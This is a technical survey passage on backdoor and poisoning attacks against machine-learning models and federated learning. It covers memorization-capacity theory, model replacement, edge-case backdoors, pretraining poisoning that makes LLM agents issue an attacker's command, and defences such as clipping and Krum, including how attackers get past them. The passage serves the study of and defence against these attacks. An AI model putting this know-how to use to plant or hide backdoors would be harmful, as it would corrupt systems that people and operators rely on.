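and answers "bird" if the score is positive. If no ordinary photograph shows a stripe, $x_3$ is always zero and the weight $w$ can take any value without changing a single ordinary answer. A car with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.9$ scores $-3.2$ whether $w$ is 0, 5 or $-1{,}000$. Paint a full stripe on the same car, so that $x_3=1$, and with $w=5$ the score becomes $1.8$. The classifier now calls it a bird.

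Training on ordinary photographs barely changes $w$, because the usual method adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, and that value is zero when a photograph has no stripe. (Many training methods also shrink every weight a little at each step, which would slowly remove the backdoor.) Striped cars labeled "bird" increase $w$. They also increase the weight for wheels, since striped cars have wheels, but thousands of ordinary cars bring that weight back down, and a large $w$ can produce the wrong labels by itself.

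Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a linear model can learn a backdoor without losing any accuracy on ordinary data. This happens when ordinary data are always zero in the direction that the poisoned training example occupies. The best classifier trained with that example then gives the same answer on every ordinary input as the best classifier trained without it. The researchers suggest that some real data sets have unused directions, such as pixels that are never lit or a category that never changes.

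### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned the idea of an unused direction into a quantity that one can define for any two-class learning problem. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers the learner could end up with, $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $h^*$ a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that labels everything correctly. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the following property. For every way of assigning labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ (each $+1$ or $-1$) to the sets, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

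$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

In words, it is the number of extra groups of inputs that the learner could label arbitrarily while still getting ordinary inputs right. Ordinary data must never fall in these groups. If a group had positive probability, at least one of the labels $+1$ and $-1$ would produce errors on ordinary data, and the second condition would fail.

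In the toy classifier, striped photographs form such a group. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier over $d$ features has a capacity of at least $d-s$ if the ordinary data vary in only $s$ independent directions. For example, if ordinary 784-pixel images vary in only 684 independent directions, a linear classifier could memorize at least 100 extra groups, and an attacker could in principle plant 100 backdoors with different triggers at once.

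Their two main theorems assume an attacker who adds mislabelled examples with the trigger to the training set, and a learning algorithm that picks whichever classifier makes the fewest training errors. The trigger must leave the correct label unchanged. For example, a car with a stripe painted on it is still a car. Under these assumptions, a backdoor attack exists if the learner has the capacity to memorize at least one set of triggered inputs, and no attack can succeed if that capacity is zero.

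The second theorem is proved by contradiction. Suppose the capacity is zero but an attack succeeds, with error rates on ordinary inputs as low as the attacker likes. If the triggered inputs had positive probability in ordinary data, getting most of them wrong would reduce clean accuracy by a fixed amount, so the error could not go that low. Their probability must therefore be zero. But $h^*$ and the backdoored classifier label them differently, and both are right on ordinary data. That makes the triggered inputs a memorizable set, which contradicts the assumption that the capacity is zero.

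A two-dimensional example illustrates a case with zero capacity. Ordinary data cover a whole disc, and the correct classifier splits it with a straight line through the centre. Any other line through the centre disagrees with the correct one on two wedges of the disc. Ordinary data fall in those wedges, so the other line makes mistakes that a large enough test would reveal. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions, leaving out points exactly on the dividing line.

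The protection is limited in practice because the theorem rules out only backdoors that lower accuracy by an arbitrarily small amount. If the data are spread evenly over the disc, tilting the line by 1.8 degrees changes the labels of 1% of the points. An operator who tolerates a one-point drop in accuracy would accept the tilted line, and a trigger that moved inputs into the mislabelled wedge would work.

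Data that cover every possible input don't guarantee zero capacity either, if the classifier is flexible enough. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and classifiers that can switch their answer at most $d$ times along the line. If the correct classifier switches $s$ times, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because giving one point the opposite label takes one switch into it and one switch out. With ten switches allowed and four needed, the learner can mislabel three single points without changing its accuracy, because a single point has probability zero. Unlike in the toy classifier, the capacity here comes from the model rather than the data.

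Memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, which measures a learner's flexibility as the largest number of points its classifiers can label in every possible way. But even a flexible learner may have no capacity left over if the ordinary task uses all of it. The theorems concern this leftover capacity, which is much harder to measure in a real network than the network's size. The proofs also use the VC dimension to extend results from training data to new inputs, and Manoj and Blum acknowledge that such arguments don't explain why neural networks generalise. For deep networks, then, memorization capacity is a good way to think about the problem but proves little. A model with no spare capacity also wouldn't protect an agent's retrieval store, because the entries sit outside the model.

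### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues, whose results on the hardness of detection appear above, also prove a theorem that connects backdoors to adversarial examples. Suppose a slight alteration, of size at most $\varepsilon$, is enough to make an honest network give the wrong answer on each of $m$ chosen inputs. Then, under a condition on the data, someone could change the weights so that the network gives those wrong answers on the unaltered inputs and still treats every ordinary input in the calculation as before.

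The proof changes a single layer. Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $W'$ the new ones, and $\Delta = W'-W$ the change. Let $z$ be the list of numbers that enters the layer for some input, and $e$ the amount by which $z$ would differ if somebody altered the input adversarially. The change must satisfy

$$\Delta z = 0 \ \text{ for every ordinary input}, \qquad \Delta z = We \ \text{ for every chosen input}$$

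The first equation sets the same condition as in the toy classifier, that the change must not affect the output on ordinary data. The second makes the layer's output on a chosen input equal to what it would have been on the adversarial version of that input. The later layers are unchanged, so they produce the same wrong answer that the adversarial version would have caused.

These are linear equations, and if they have a solution they usually have many. Wang and colleagues take the smallest and show that

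$$\|\Delta\| \leq \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

for a fully connected ReLU network in which no layer stretches any vector. Here $\|\Delta\|$ is the most that the change can stretch a vector of length one, and $\rho$ (the smallest singular value of the matrix of layer inputs) measures how different the data points look to the layer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $m=100$ and $\rho=2$, the change is at most 0.5. If two data points look almost identical to the layer, $\rho$ is close to zero and the bound is useless.

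The proof also shows that, for any chosen input and any ordinary one, $\|\Delta\|$ is at least the length of $We$ divided by the distance between the two inputs as they enter the layer. A backdoor on an input that closely resembles an ordinary one therefore needs a large change. Wang and colleagues take this as an indirect argument for choosing unusual inputs.

The theorem requires $ZZ^{\top}$ to be invertible, where $Z$ is the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs for all the data points, ordinary and chosen. This is a demanding condition because no row can be a linear combination of the others. The layer's input must therefore be at least as wide as the number of data points, so an input of 512 numbers allows at most 512 data points.

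The image experiments in the same paper don't meet this condition. The training data are 50,000 ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and 784 chosen ones. The network, VGG-9, ends in a fully connected layer with 512 inputs, about a hundredth of what the theorem needs. Its other layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the image, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. Even the largest of these filters takes only 4,608 numbers at a time. The guarantee also covers only the ordinary inputs included in the calculation, so protecting the score on a held-out set would require adding those photographs and widening the layer further.

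Where the condition holds, the layer is wide enough to send every data point to any output one likes. An attacker could give each chosen aeroplane the layer output of some genuine truck, and the network would classify it as a truck, with no need for an adversarial example. The adversarial examples only add a bound on the size of the change. Wang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, but that inference depends on the condition holding.

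Backdoors are still possible in narrower networks, and Wang and colleagues planted them in VGG-9. The equations can have a solution with any number of ordinary inputs, provided those inputs leave some directions unused, as in the example with $d-s$ spare directions. An attacker also doesn't need to keep every ordinary output exactly the same, because a model with small changes can still pass an accuracy test.

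The backdoor was installed by training, but the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. To calculate them from the formula, an attacker would need the layer's inputs for all the ordinary data, and a participant in federated learning doesn't have the other participants' data. Experiments are needed to show whether training on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled examples produces weights with the same effect.

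### Shrinking the model

If backdoors use spare capacity, a smaller model should resist them better. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested that excess capacity helps the attacker, and Wang and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated federated systems. The first classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with a backdoor that labelled a particular airline's planes as trucks. Wang and colleagues compared VGG-9 networks of different widths for this task, including one with half the usual number of channels in each convolutional layer and therefore about a quarter of the weights. The second system classified tweets as positive or negative, with a backdoor that labelled praise for a particular film director as negative. It used an LSTM, an older kind of network for text, with the size of its word embeddings and internal state set to 25, 50, 100 or 200.

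In both systems, larger models were easier to backdoor. The wide image network was easy to backdoor, while the thin one was difficult. The text model was easy to backdoor at sizes of 100 and 200, and harder below that. But the smaller models were also worse at their main tasks. Wang and colleagues plot this drop in performance without giving figures in the text, and conclude that an operator who picks a small model to guard against backdoors gives up some ordinary accuracy.

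The result is consistent with the capacity explanation but doesn't establish that capacity is the cause. A narrow network may learn any rare pattern slowly, including legitimate ones, and the experiment used only one backdoor per task. The parameter counts also give reason not to equate size with spare capacity. With a vocabulary of 135,071 words, the word embeddings alone had about 3.4 million parameters in the smallest text model and 27 million in the largest.

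A gentler option is to keep the large model and limit how much training can change it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, a rank of $r=8$ leaves 16,384 numbers to train, compared with over a million in full fine-tuning. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on six text-classification tasks, mainly using the language model BERT-large. LoRA resisted backdoors up to 30% better on some tasks and about equally well on one. Raising the rank weakened this resistance, while accuracy after training on clean data stayed stable at ranks from 4 to 512.

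When Liang and colleagues flipped training labels at random, it hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, a drawback that did not show up in clean accuracy. An operator who screens for accuracy might accept that tradeoff, because the screen can catch random flipping. However, low-rank training used a learning rate ten times higher than high-rank training and full fine-tuning did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

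### Does size matter in large language models?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that their attack succeeded much more often in larger models. They trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) each, with the same small share of poisoned text. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that types commands into a computer. They measured attack success at the action stage, as the share of triggered prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. For the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the rate was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. For the other kind, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

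The 92.7% success rate counts the best of 32 attempts per prompt, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If every prompt had the same chance of success, that rate would correspond to about 8% per attempt, though the true average is probably higher because prompts differ. Poisoning did not appear to reduce ordinary performance. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. On ordinary command-line tasks at the end of training, the models with the more effective poison design got the first part of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. They matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

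An earlier study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), found that model size had almost no effect on the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor. The study trained models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If spare capacity had been the bottleneck, the smallest model should have been the hardest to poison.

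The finding that the number of documents matters more than their share agrees with a theorem by Manoj and Blum, in which a certain number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of how much clean data surrounds them. However, the number in the theorem grows with the VC dimension, while the number in the experiment hardly changed as the models grew twentyfold. The results don't contradict each other, because the theorem gives an amount that is always sufficient, but it is a poor guide to how many poisoned documents are needed to backdoor a language model.

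Both studies gave models of different sizes the same number of poisoned documents, so that design choice can't explain why their results disagree. One likely reason is that Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish at the end of the training run that contained the poison, while the agents in the later study had to retain a rare association through several further stages of clean training and then act on it. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining such an association, but they didn't test this. In their experiment, the amount of text per parameter also fell from about 167 tokens in the smallest model to 25 in the largest.

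Producing gibberish on cue is also a very simple behaviour, and a model with 600 million parameters probably has ample room for it. The capacity explanation requires only enough room for the ordinary task and a little more. Extra size beyond that may help an attacker for other reasons, such as faster learning from few examples or better retention, and neither study separates these effects from that of capacity.

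## Model replacement in federated learning

In federated learning, the server averages the participants' model updates, so no single participant controls the final model. Averaging dilutes a backdoor that one participant adds, even if the network has room for it.

The toy classifier with the racing-stripe weight $w$ shows how much averaging weakens a backdoor. Suppose ten participants train it and the server averages their copies equally. Nine have no photographs of striped cars, so their training leaves $w$ at zero. The tenth labels striped cars as birds and sends back a copy with $w=5$, which is enough to plant the backdoor in that copy. In the average, $w$ is only $0.5$ and the striped car's score is negative again, at $-2.7$, so the classifier still calls it a car. With 100 participants, $w$ would be $0.05$. An attacker could increase $w$ by taking part in many rounds, but in a real network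 the honest updates also reduce it between the attacker's turns. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this kind of attack, which changes only the training data, worked very slowly even when the server selected the attacker often.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also saw a way around the dilution caused by averaging. A plain average doesn't limit how far one value can pull it. If one of ten people is a billionaire, the group's average wealth is at least 100 million. Poisoning only the data produces an update of roughly ordinary size, but a participant who controls the software can send any numbers, including an update large enough to outweigh the rest. The new global model is then close to the one the attacker trained, which is why the researchers call the attack model replacement. It works best late in training, when the honest updates mostly cancel each other out and so do little to offset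 the attacker's.

Everyone will now be using the attacker's model, so it has to perform well on the ordinary task. The attacker trains it on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and its accuracy on clean data stays high.

### The 2018 experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated systems. One classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had 100 participants, and the server picked ten participants at random each round. The researchers gave each one an uneven mix of the ten classes, to imitate how real people's photographs differ. The backdoor made the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had photographs of such cars.

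The other system predicted the next word in Reddit posts, as a phone keyboard does. Each participant was one of 83,293 Reddit users, who had 247 posts on average, and 100 participants took part in each round. The backdoor made the model suggest a word the attacker chose after the opening of a particular sentence. The researchers measured ordinary performance on 5,034 held-out posts from the month before the training data.

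In both systems, one malicious participant using model replacement in one round immediately raised the global model's success rate on the backdoor task to almost 100%, without reducing its accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data alone, from one participant in one round, did not plant the backdoor at all.

Model replacement has just as large an advantage over data poisoning when the attacker controls several participants over 100 rounds. In the photograph task, an attacker with 1% of the participants did as well with model replacement as one with 20% did with data poisoning. In the word-prediction task, 0.01% of the participants, or eight people, gave an average backdoor success rate of 50%, which is high for a task where the model's accuracy on ordinary words never got much above 20%. It is less clear how many participants data poisoning would need for the same result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues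 put it at 400 in their introduction, but the 2.5% they report with the results would be about 2,000. On either figure, data poisoning needs at least 50 times as many participants as model replacement.

They also planted ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Immediately after the attack, the global model reached at least 90% success on all ten, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They considered the drop negligible given how much accuracy already varied between rounds. An accuracy test that tolerated a one-point drop would have missed all ten backdoors.

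These older experiments used networks with 2.7 million and 10 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and a server that averaged all the updates it received without any defence.

### Why backdoors fade

After the attack, training continues without the attacker. Each later round adds honest updates that change some of the weights that hold the backdoor, so the backdoor's success rate gradually falls.

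How quickly a backdoor fades depends on how closely the honest participants' data relate to its trigger. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars are closer to the honest participants' own photographs. Sentence backdoors lasted longer when an unusual opening led to a common word. Those with a common opening faded quickly, although even a fairly poor one lasted more than 20 rounds.

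Word embeddings make up 94% of the word model's weights, and a participant's training changes only the embeddings of words that occur in that participant's posts, so few participants change the weights that the backdoor relies on if its trigger uses rare words.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is inserted. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, when all participants were still training the model on the same common words and their combined update was large. Backdoors inserted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time, because by then the honest updates mostly reflected differences between participants and cancelled out.

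Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, worked out a formula for the fading. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that the attack still makes to the global model's weights at step $t$. For a single honest participant, and leaving out the averaging, their estimate is

$$\delta_t \approx (I - \alpha H)\,\delta_{t-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $H$ describes the curvature of the honest loss, meaning how strongly honest training pushes back when the weights move. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the attack's effect by $1-\alpha h$. If $\alpha h$ is 0.1, about 12% of the effect is left after 20 steps. If $h$ is zero, all of it is left, however long the honest participants train.

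The stripe weight in the toy classifier is a direction with zero curvature, since changing it doesn't affect the loss on ordinary photographs. In experiments on small pictures of clothing, the researchers found that $H\delta_t$ was close to zero whenever an attack was effective, as the formula predicts. Their attacks made the model misclassify particular chosen pictures without a trigger, but the derivation doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. It also suggests that honest participants can counter an attack by adding a little noise along the flat directions as they train. In the researchers' tests, this largely removed the effect of an attack within five rounds.

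A backdoor can also return after it seems to have gone. In the photograph experiments, the success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think the attack moved the model towards a region where many good solutions contain the backdoor. In their view, honest updates then carried the model away from the attacker's exact solution, but it later settled into one of those solutions. An operator who knew the trigger and tested for it at the low point would have concluded too early that the backdoor was gone.

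### Auditing each participant's accuracy

Model replacement may be detectable. An update large enough to dominate the average is unusual, and the participant's model may perform badly on the main task by itself even though the averaged model performs well. A server could therefore score every submitted model on a test set and reject those with abnormally low accuracy. Unlike the with-and-without comparison that Fang and colleagues proposed, this check scores each local model alone.

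Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested how such an audit would affect honest participants. They took the CIFAR-10 system after 10,000 rounds, when the global model had reached 91% accuracy, and ran 100 more rounds. They chose this stage to favour the audit, since local models come to resemble the global one as training converges. Even so, 28 of the 100 participants at some point submitted a model with 10% accuracy, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every photograph, since there are ten classes.

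None of the 28 had done anything wrong. Their photographs covered the ten classes very unevenly, and local training took large steps. A participant whose photographs are nearly all ships and horses can easily end up with a model that no longer recognizes the other eight classes. That model may still be useful when averaged with nine others, because it carries information about ships and horses that they lack. When the researchers divided the photographs more unevenly among participants, more of them submitted models this bad.

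No accuracy threshold works well for the operator. A strict one rejects honest participants along with the attacker. One low enough to accept every honest participant would have to accept models that do no better than guessing, so it would reject almost nothing and would let a backdoored update through.

How much harm a strict threshold does depends on what rejection means. If one bad score gets a participant banned, the system loses 28% of its honest participants within 100 rounds. Dropping only the bad submission is much milder. With ten participants a round there were about 1,000 submissions, and none of the 28 participants with a bad score scored 10% every time, so the share of bad submissions could be as low as 3%, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues don't report it. They do say that excluding all such contributions would have produced a poor global model, but not how poor. The 28 participants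 are therefore good evidence that low accuracy is an unreliable sign of malice, but weaker evidence of how much dropping only bad submissions would harm the model.

### RONI with uneven data

Another experiment found the same problem with a method closer to the accuracy screen. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against sybils (fake identities controlled by one attacker) that looks for participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. In an appendix, they tested the older alternative, RONI, by measuring how each participant's update changed the model's performance on a validation set of 10,000 handwritten digits, with all ten digits evenly represented.

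Ten honest participants each held examples of only one digit, and five malicious ones held pictures of the digit 1 labelled as 7. Over 3,000 rounds of training, RONI gave a negative score, which means rejection, to all five attackers but also to every honest participant except the one who held the 1s.

A participant who has only 4s sends an update that makes the model more likely to answer "4", which usually hurts performance on a validation set where nine in ten digits are something else. The participant with the 1s was probably an exception because the attackers were training the model to read 1s as 7s, so any update that favoured 1s undid some of the damage.

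This division of the data was extreme, since real participants would seldom hold a single class. The attack was also not a backdoor, because it had no trigger and affected every 1 in the test set. In a smaller version with two attackers, Fung and colleagues found that accuracy on the digit 1 fell from 96.5% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. If all ten digits are equally common, overall accuracy fell from about 91% to about 80%. An operator who tested only the finished model, without judging participants, would have noticed the drop at once. The same test would miss a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

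### Secure aggregation

Many operators can't run either of these tests because they have arranged not to see anyone's update. An update can reveal some of a user's private data even though the data stay on the phone. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a keyboard model in which at least one weight changes only if the user has typed a certain word. Anyone who saw which of these weights had changed could list the words the user had recently typed.

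The server doesn't need to see individual updates, though, only their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google designed a protocol that shows it only the sum. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their value and the other subtracts from theirs. Suppose A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6, and in each pair the one earlier in the alphabet adds.

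| Participant | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +7 +2 | 14 |
| B | 3 | −7 +6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −2 −6 | −4 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server gets the correct total of 12 and learns none of the three values. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so a masked value looks random. Every participant masks millions of weights this way.

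Phones often lose their connection, which leaves uncancelled masks in the sum. Participants therefore split the secrets behind their masks into pieces beforehand and share them with the others, so that enough participants together can rebuild the masks of anyone who drops out. But if the missing update arrives late, the server could remove the rebuilt masks and read it. To prevent this, each participant adds a second kind of mask, and honest participants never help the server remove both kinds for the same person. The protocol works with up to a third of participants dropping out, and for about 1,000 users and a million weights it increases the data each user sends by 73%.

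Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that Google has used secure aggregation to train language models for its phone keyboard and the text-selection feature in Android. By May 2026, Google had deployed two generations of such protocols at scale, according to Gascón and Raykova (2026) in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. They say wider use has been limited because phones must stay online through several rounds of messages. They present a new protocol that needs only one message per phone, but it is for collecting statistics, not for training models.

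Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't test each participant's model for accuracy or compute the average with and without one update. It can only compare the new global model with the old one. If accuracy fell, the server could discard the whole round, but it would lose the honest updates too and would not know which participant was responsible. A backdoor planted by model replacement would probably not lower accuracy anyway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes their attack easier because the server can't inspect what each participant submits, but they still regard it as essential for privacy.

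### Limiting the size of updates

Because one update can dominate an average, the server could take the median of each weight instead. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this with no attack under way, and it lowered the word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. The accuracy fell because a median excludes the updates of participants whose data are unusual, and learning from such people is a large part of the reason to use federated learning.

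A gentler option is to keep the average and cap the size of each update. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a group mostly at Google replied to the 2018 experiments by testing this. The size of an update $\Delta$ is its norm $\|\Delta\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping with a bound $M$ replaces the update by

$$\frac{\Delta}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta\|/M\right)}$$

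With a bound of 3, an update of size 2 goes through unchanged, and one of size 30 shrinks to a tenth of its size. The attacker can still send a backdoor, but averaging dilutes it about as much as it dilutes everyone else's updates.

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 digits each, and 30 people took part in each round. The backdoor made the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s, while everyone else's 7s were supposed to stay 7s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a size below 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting update size to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack alone, but it helped once the server also added slight random noise to every weight. The paper gives the noise level as 0.025, but calls it a variance in the text and a standard deviation in the chart. The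 defence didn't depend on secrecy, because the attacker was allowed to know the limit and stay just within it.

They also found that, without any defence, the attack weakened when the attacker controlled less than 1% of participants. In a system of ten million phones, a size they consider realistic, 1% would be 100,000. Yet Bagdasaryan and colleagues had succeeded with eight of 83,293 Reddit users.

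Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the honest participants' data. In the 2018 photograph experiments, only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labeled examples of the targeted 7s, so honest updates could help repair the model. This repair matters most when the server seldom picks an attacker. With eight attackers among 83,293 users and 100 places a round, the server picks one about once in 100 rounds, so the backdoor must last many rounds between turns to average a 50% success rate over 100 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already noted that a backdoor disappears faster when honest participants hold similar data.

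The two groups also disagree about how much clipping and noise harm a model's ordinary accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried both on the word model, with 1,000 participants a round. At the bound they used, clipping kept out five of their ten backdoors, but others still worked if the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round, and settings strict enough to stop those greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Recognizing digits is much easier than predicting words, so a digit model may tolerate stricter clipping without harm. Sun and colleagues don't explain how to choose the bound or the amount of noise, so an operator with a new task would have to find both by trial and error. Clipping also seems to work far better against a single oversized update than against a sustained attack. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that it cut the success rate of a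 one-round attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero, but that of a sustained attack only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

A server that uses secure aggregation can't see how large an update is, and in 2019 efficiently enforcing a size limit on these hidden updates was still an open problem. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server cryptographically that the update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. *Armadillo* (2025) uses the same kind of check. These systems can therefore limit the size of updates without giving up privacy, but no one has managed to make them check the accuracy of individual updates privately.

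Lycklama and colleagues also found that a size limit reliably prevented a single participant from replacing the model when the backdoor targeted common kinds of input, such as ordinary 7s. The limit was much less effective when the targets were so rare that honest participants hardly ever held an example. Wang and colleagues had based their answer to the 2019 paper on such inputs.

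## Edge-case backdoors

Honest training tends to correct a backdoor when honest participants hold inputs like the ones it targets. Wang and colleagues therefore studied backdoors on inputs that almost nobody holds, and called them edge-case backdoors. Their definition starts from the distribution $P_X$ of ordinary inputs. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ is a $p$-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x) \leq p \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

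for some small $p$ above zero. (Here $p$ limits the probability of each single input. In the earlier formulas it was the share of all triggered inputs taken together.) The definition puts no condition on the labels $y$, so an honest person's collection of unusual photographs can satisfy it just as well as an attacker's mislabelled one.

An edge-case input has to be improbable compared with other inputs. Low probability alone is too easy a condition to meet, because any particular photograph, even of an ordinary car, is very unlikely to turn up again pixel for pixel. For one task, Wang and colleagues used a statistical model of handwritten digits to estimate how probable their unfamiliar sevens were, and found them far less probable than the digits in a standard test set.

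The inputs are rare but valid. For example, an untampered model would normally recognise a plane in an unfamiliar livery. As with the racing stripe, the trigger is an unusual feature already in the input, so the attacker need not be present or know whose input it is. The harm falls on anyone whose input resembles the attacker's examples. Wang and colleagues expect such failures to be infrequent but concentrated in small groups, such as people in a particular ethnic dress or people whose handwriting is uncommon in the United States.

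### Five tasks

The experiments covered five simulated federated systems. The last column gives each model's accuracy on ordinary inputs when the experiment began.

| Task | Participants (per round) | Rare inputs | Output the attacker wants | Starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" | 77.7% |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 (30) | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" | 88% |
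| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class | 69.0% |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 (10) | Praise for a particular film director | "negative" | 75% |
| Next word (Reddit) | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word | 18.9% |

For the first task, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes and shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images. They kept 49 for testing and added three rotated copies of each, so the measured success of this backdoor depends on only 49 distinct photographs. The sevens come from ARDIS, a collection of digits that priests wrote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Reddit result is the weakest evidence of the five, because the researchers tested the model on the same data the attacker had trained it on. A high score shows that the model memorised those sentences,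 but not that it would treat new sentences about Athens the same way.

CIFAR-10 has no Southwest planes in its training or test images, so the standard test can't detect this backdoor. But Southwest is one of the largest American airlines, and a classifier used at a US airport would have to classify its planes all day. A test set from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, so it is least informative about the inputs that honest participants have trained the model on least.

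Wang and colleagues report that the backdoors worked across these tasks when 0.5% to 1% of participants were adversarial, or one or two people in the CIFAR-10 system and 400 to 800 in the Reddit one. In most of the experiments, a single attacker took part every tenth round, filling one of every 100 participant slots in the CIFAR-10 system. Attackers who took part less often needed more time, but even one who appeared once in 100 rounds gradually planted the backdoor given enough training.

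### Krum and the other defences

Wang and colleagues tried the attacks with the planes, sevens and tweets against norm clipping and three rules that replace the plain average. One rule, RFA, takes a geometric median, roughly the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The other two, Krum and its variant Multi-Krum, select updates that lie close to others. Wang and colleagues also tested a fifth defence on the planes, adding slight random noise to the global model.

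Suppose the server receives $n$ updates and assumes that at most $f$ are malicious. Krum gives update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \left\|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\right\|^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. Krum adopts the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, as used in these experiments, averages the $n-f$ updates with the lowest scores.

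In an invented example, five participants each send one number, 10, 12, 13, 16 and 40, and the server assumes one of them is malicious. Krum scores each number by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, which gives 13, 5, 10, 25 and 1,305, and adopts 12 because it has the lowest score. Multi-Krum drops 40 and averages the other four to get 12.75. The number 40 would score 1,305 whether it came from an attacker or from an honest participant with unusual data. According to *Fairis* (2026), Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that malicious updates are statistical outliers.

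Bagdasaryan and colleagues had objected to Krum two years earlier. Krum relies on participants having similar data, which federated learning doesn't guarantee, and adopting one participant's model outright lets others partly reconstruct that participant's training data. An attacker whose update Krum picks also replaces the global model without having to outweigh everyone else's updates.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, some attackers could change only their training data. Krum stopped them on both the planes and the tweets, but Multi-Krum stopped them only on the planes. Clipping and RFA slowed them down but didn't stop them. Attackers who also controlled the training software got past all four defences. Adding enough noise weakened the backdoor but also lowered ordinary accuracy. The researchers don't claim that their attacks would defeat every defence.

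They present success rates as curves. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, reran the plane and digit tasks and tabulated the results, along with those of their own filter, also called FedGrad. They let the attacker control 25% of participants, so their numbers describe a far stronger opponent than one with 0.5% or 1%. These are the figures for attackers who changed only their data, over 1,000 rounds:

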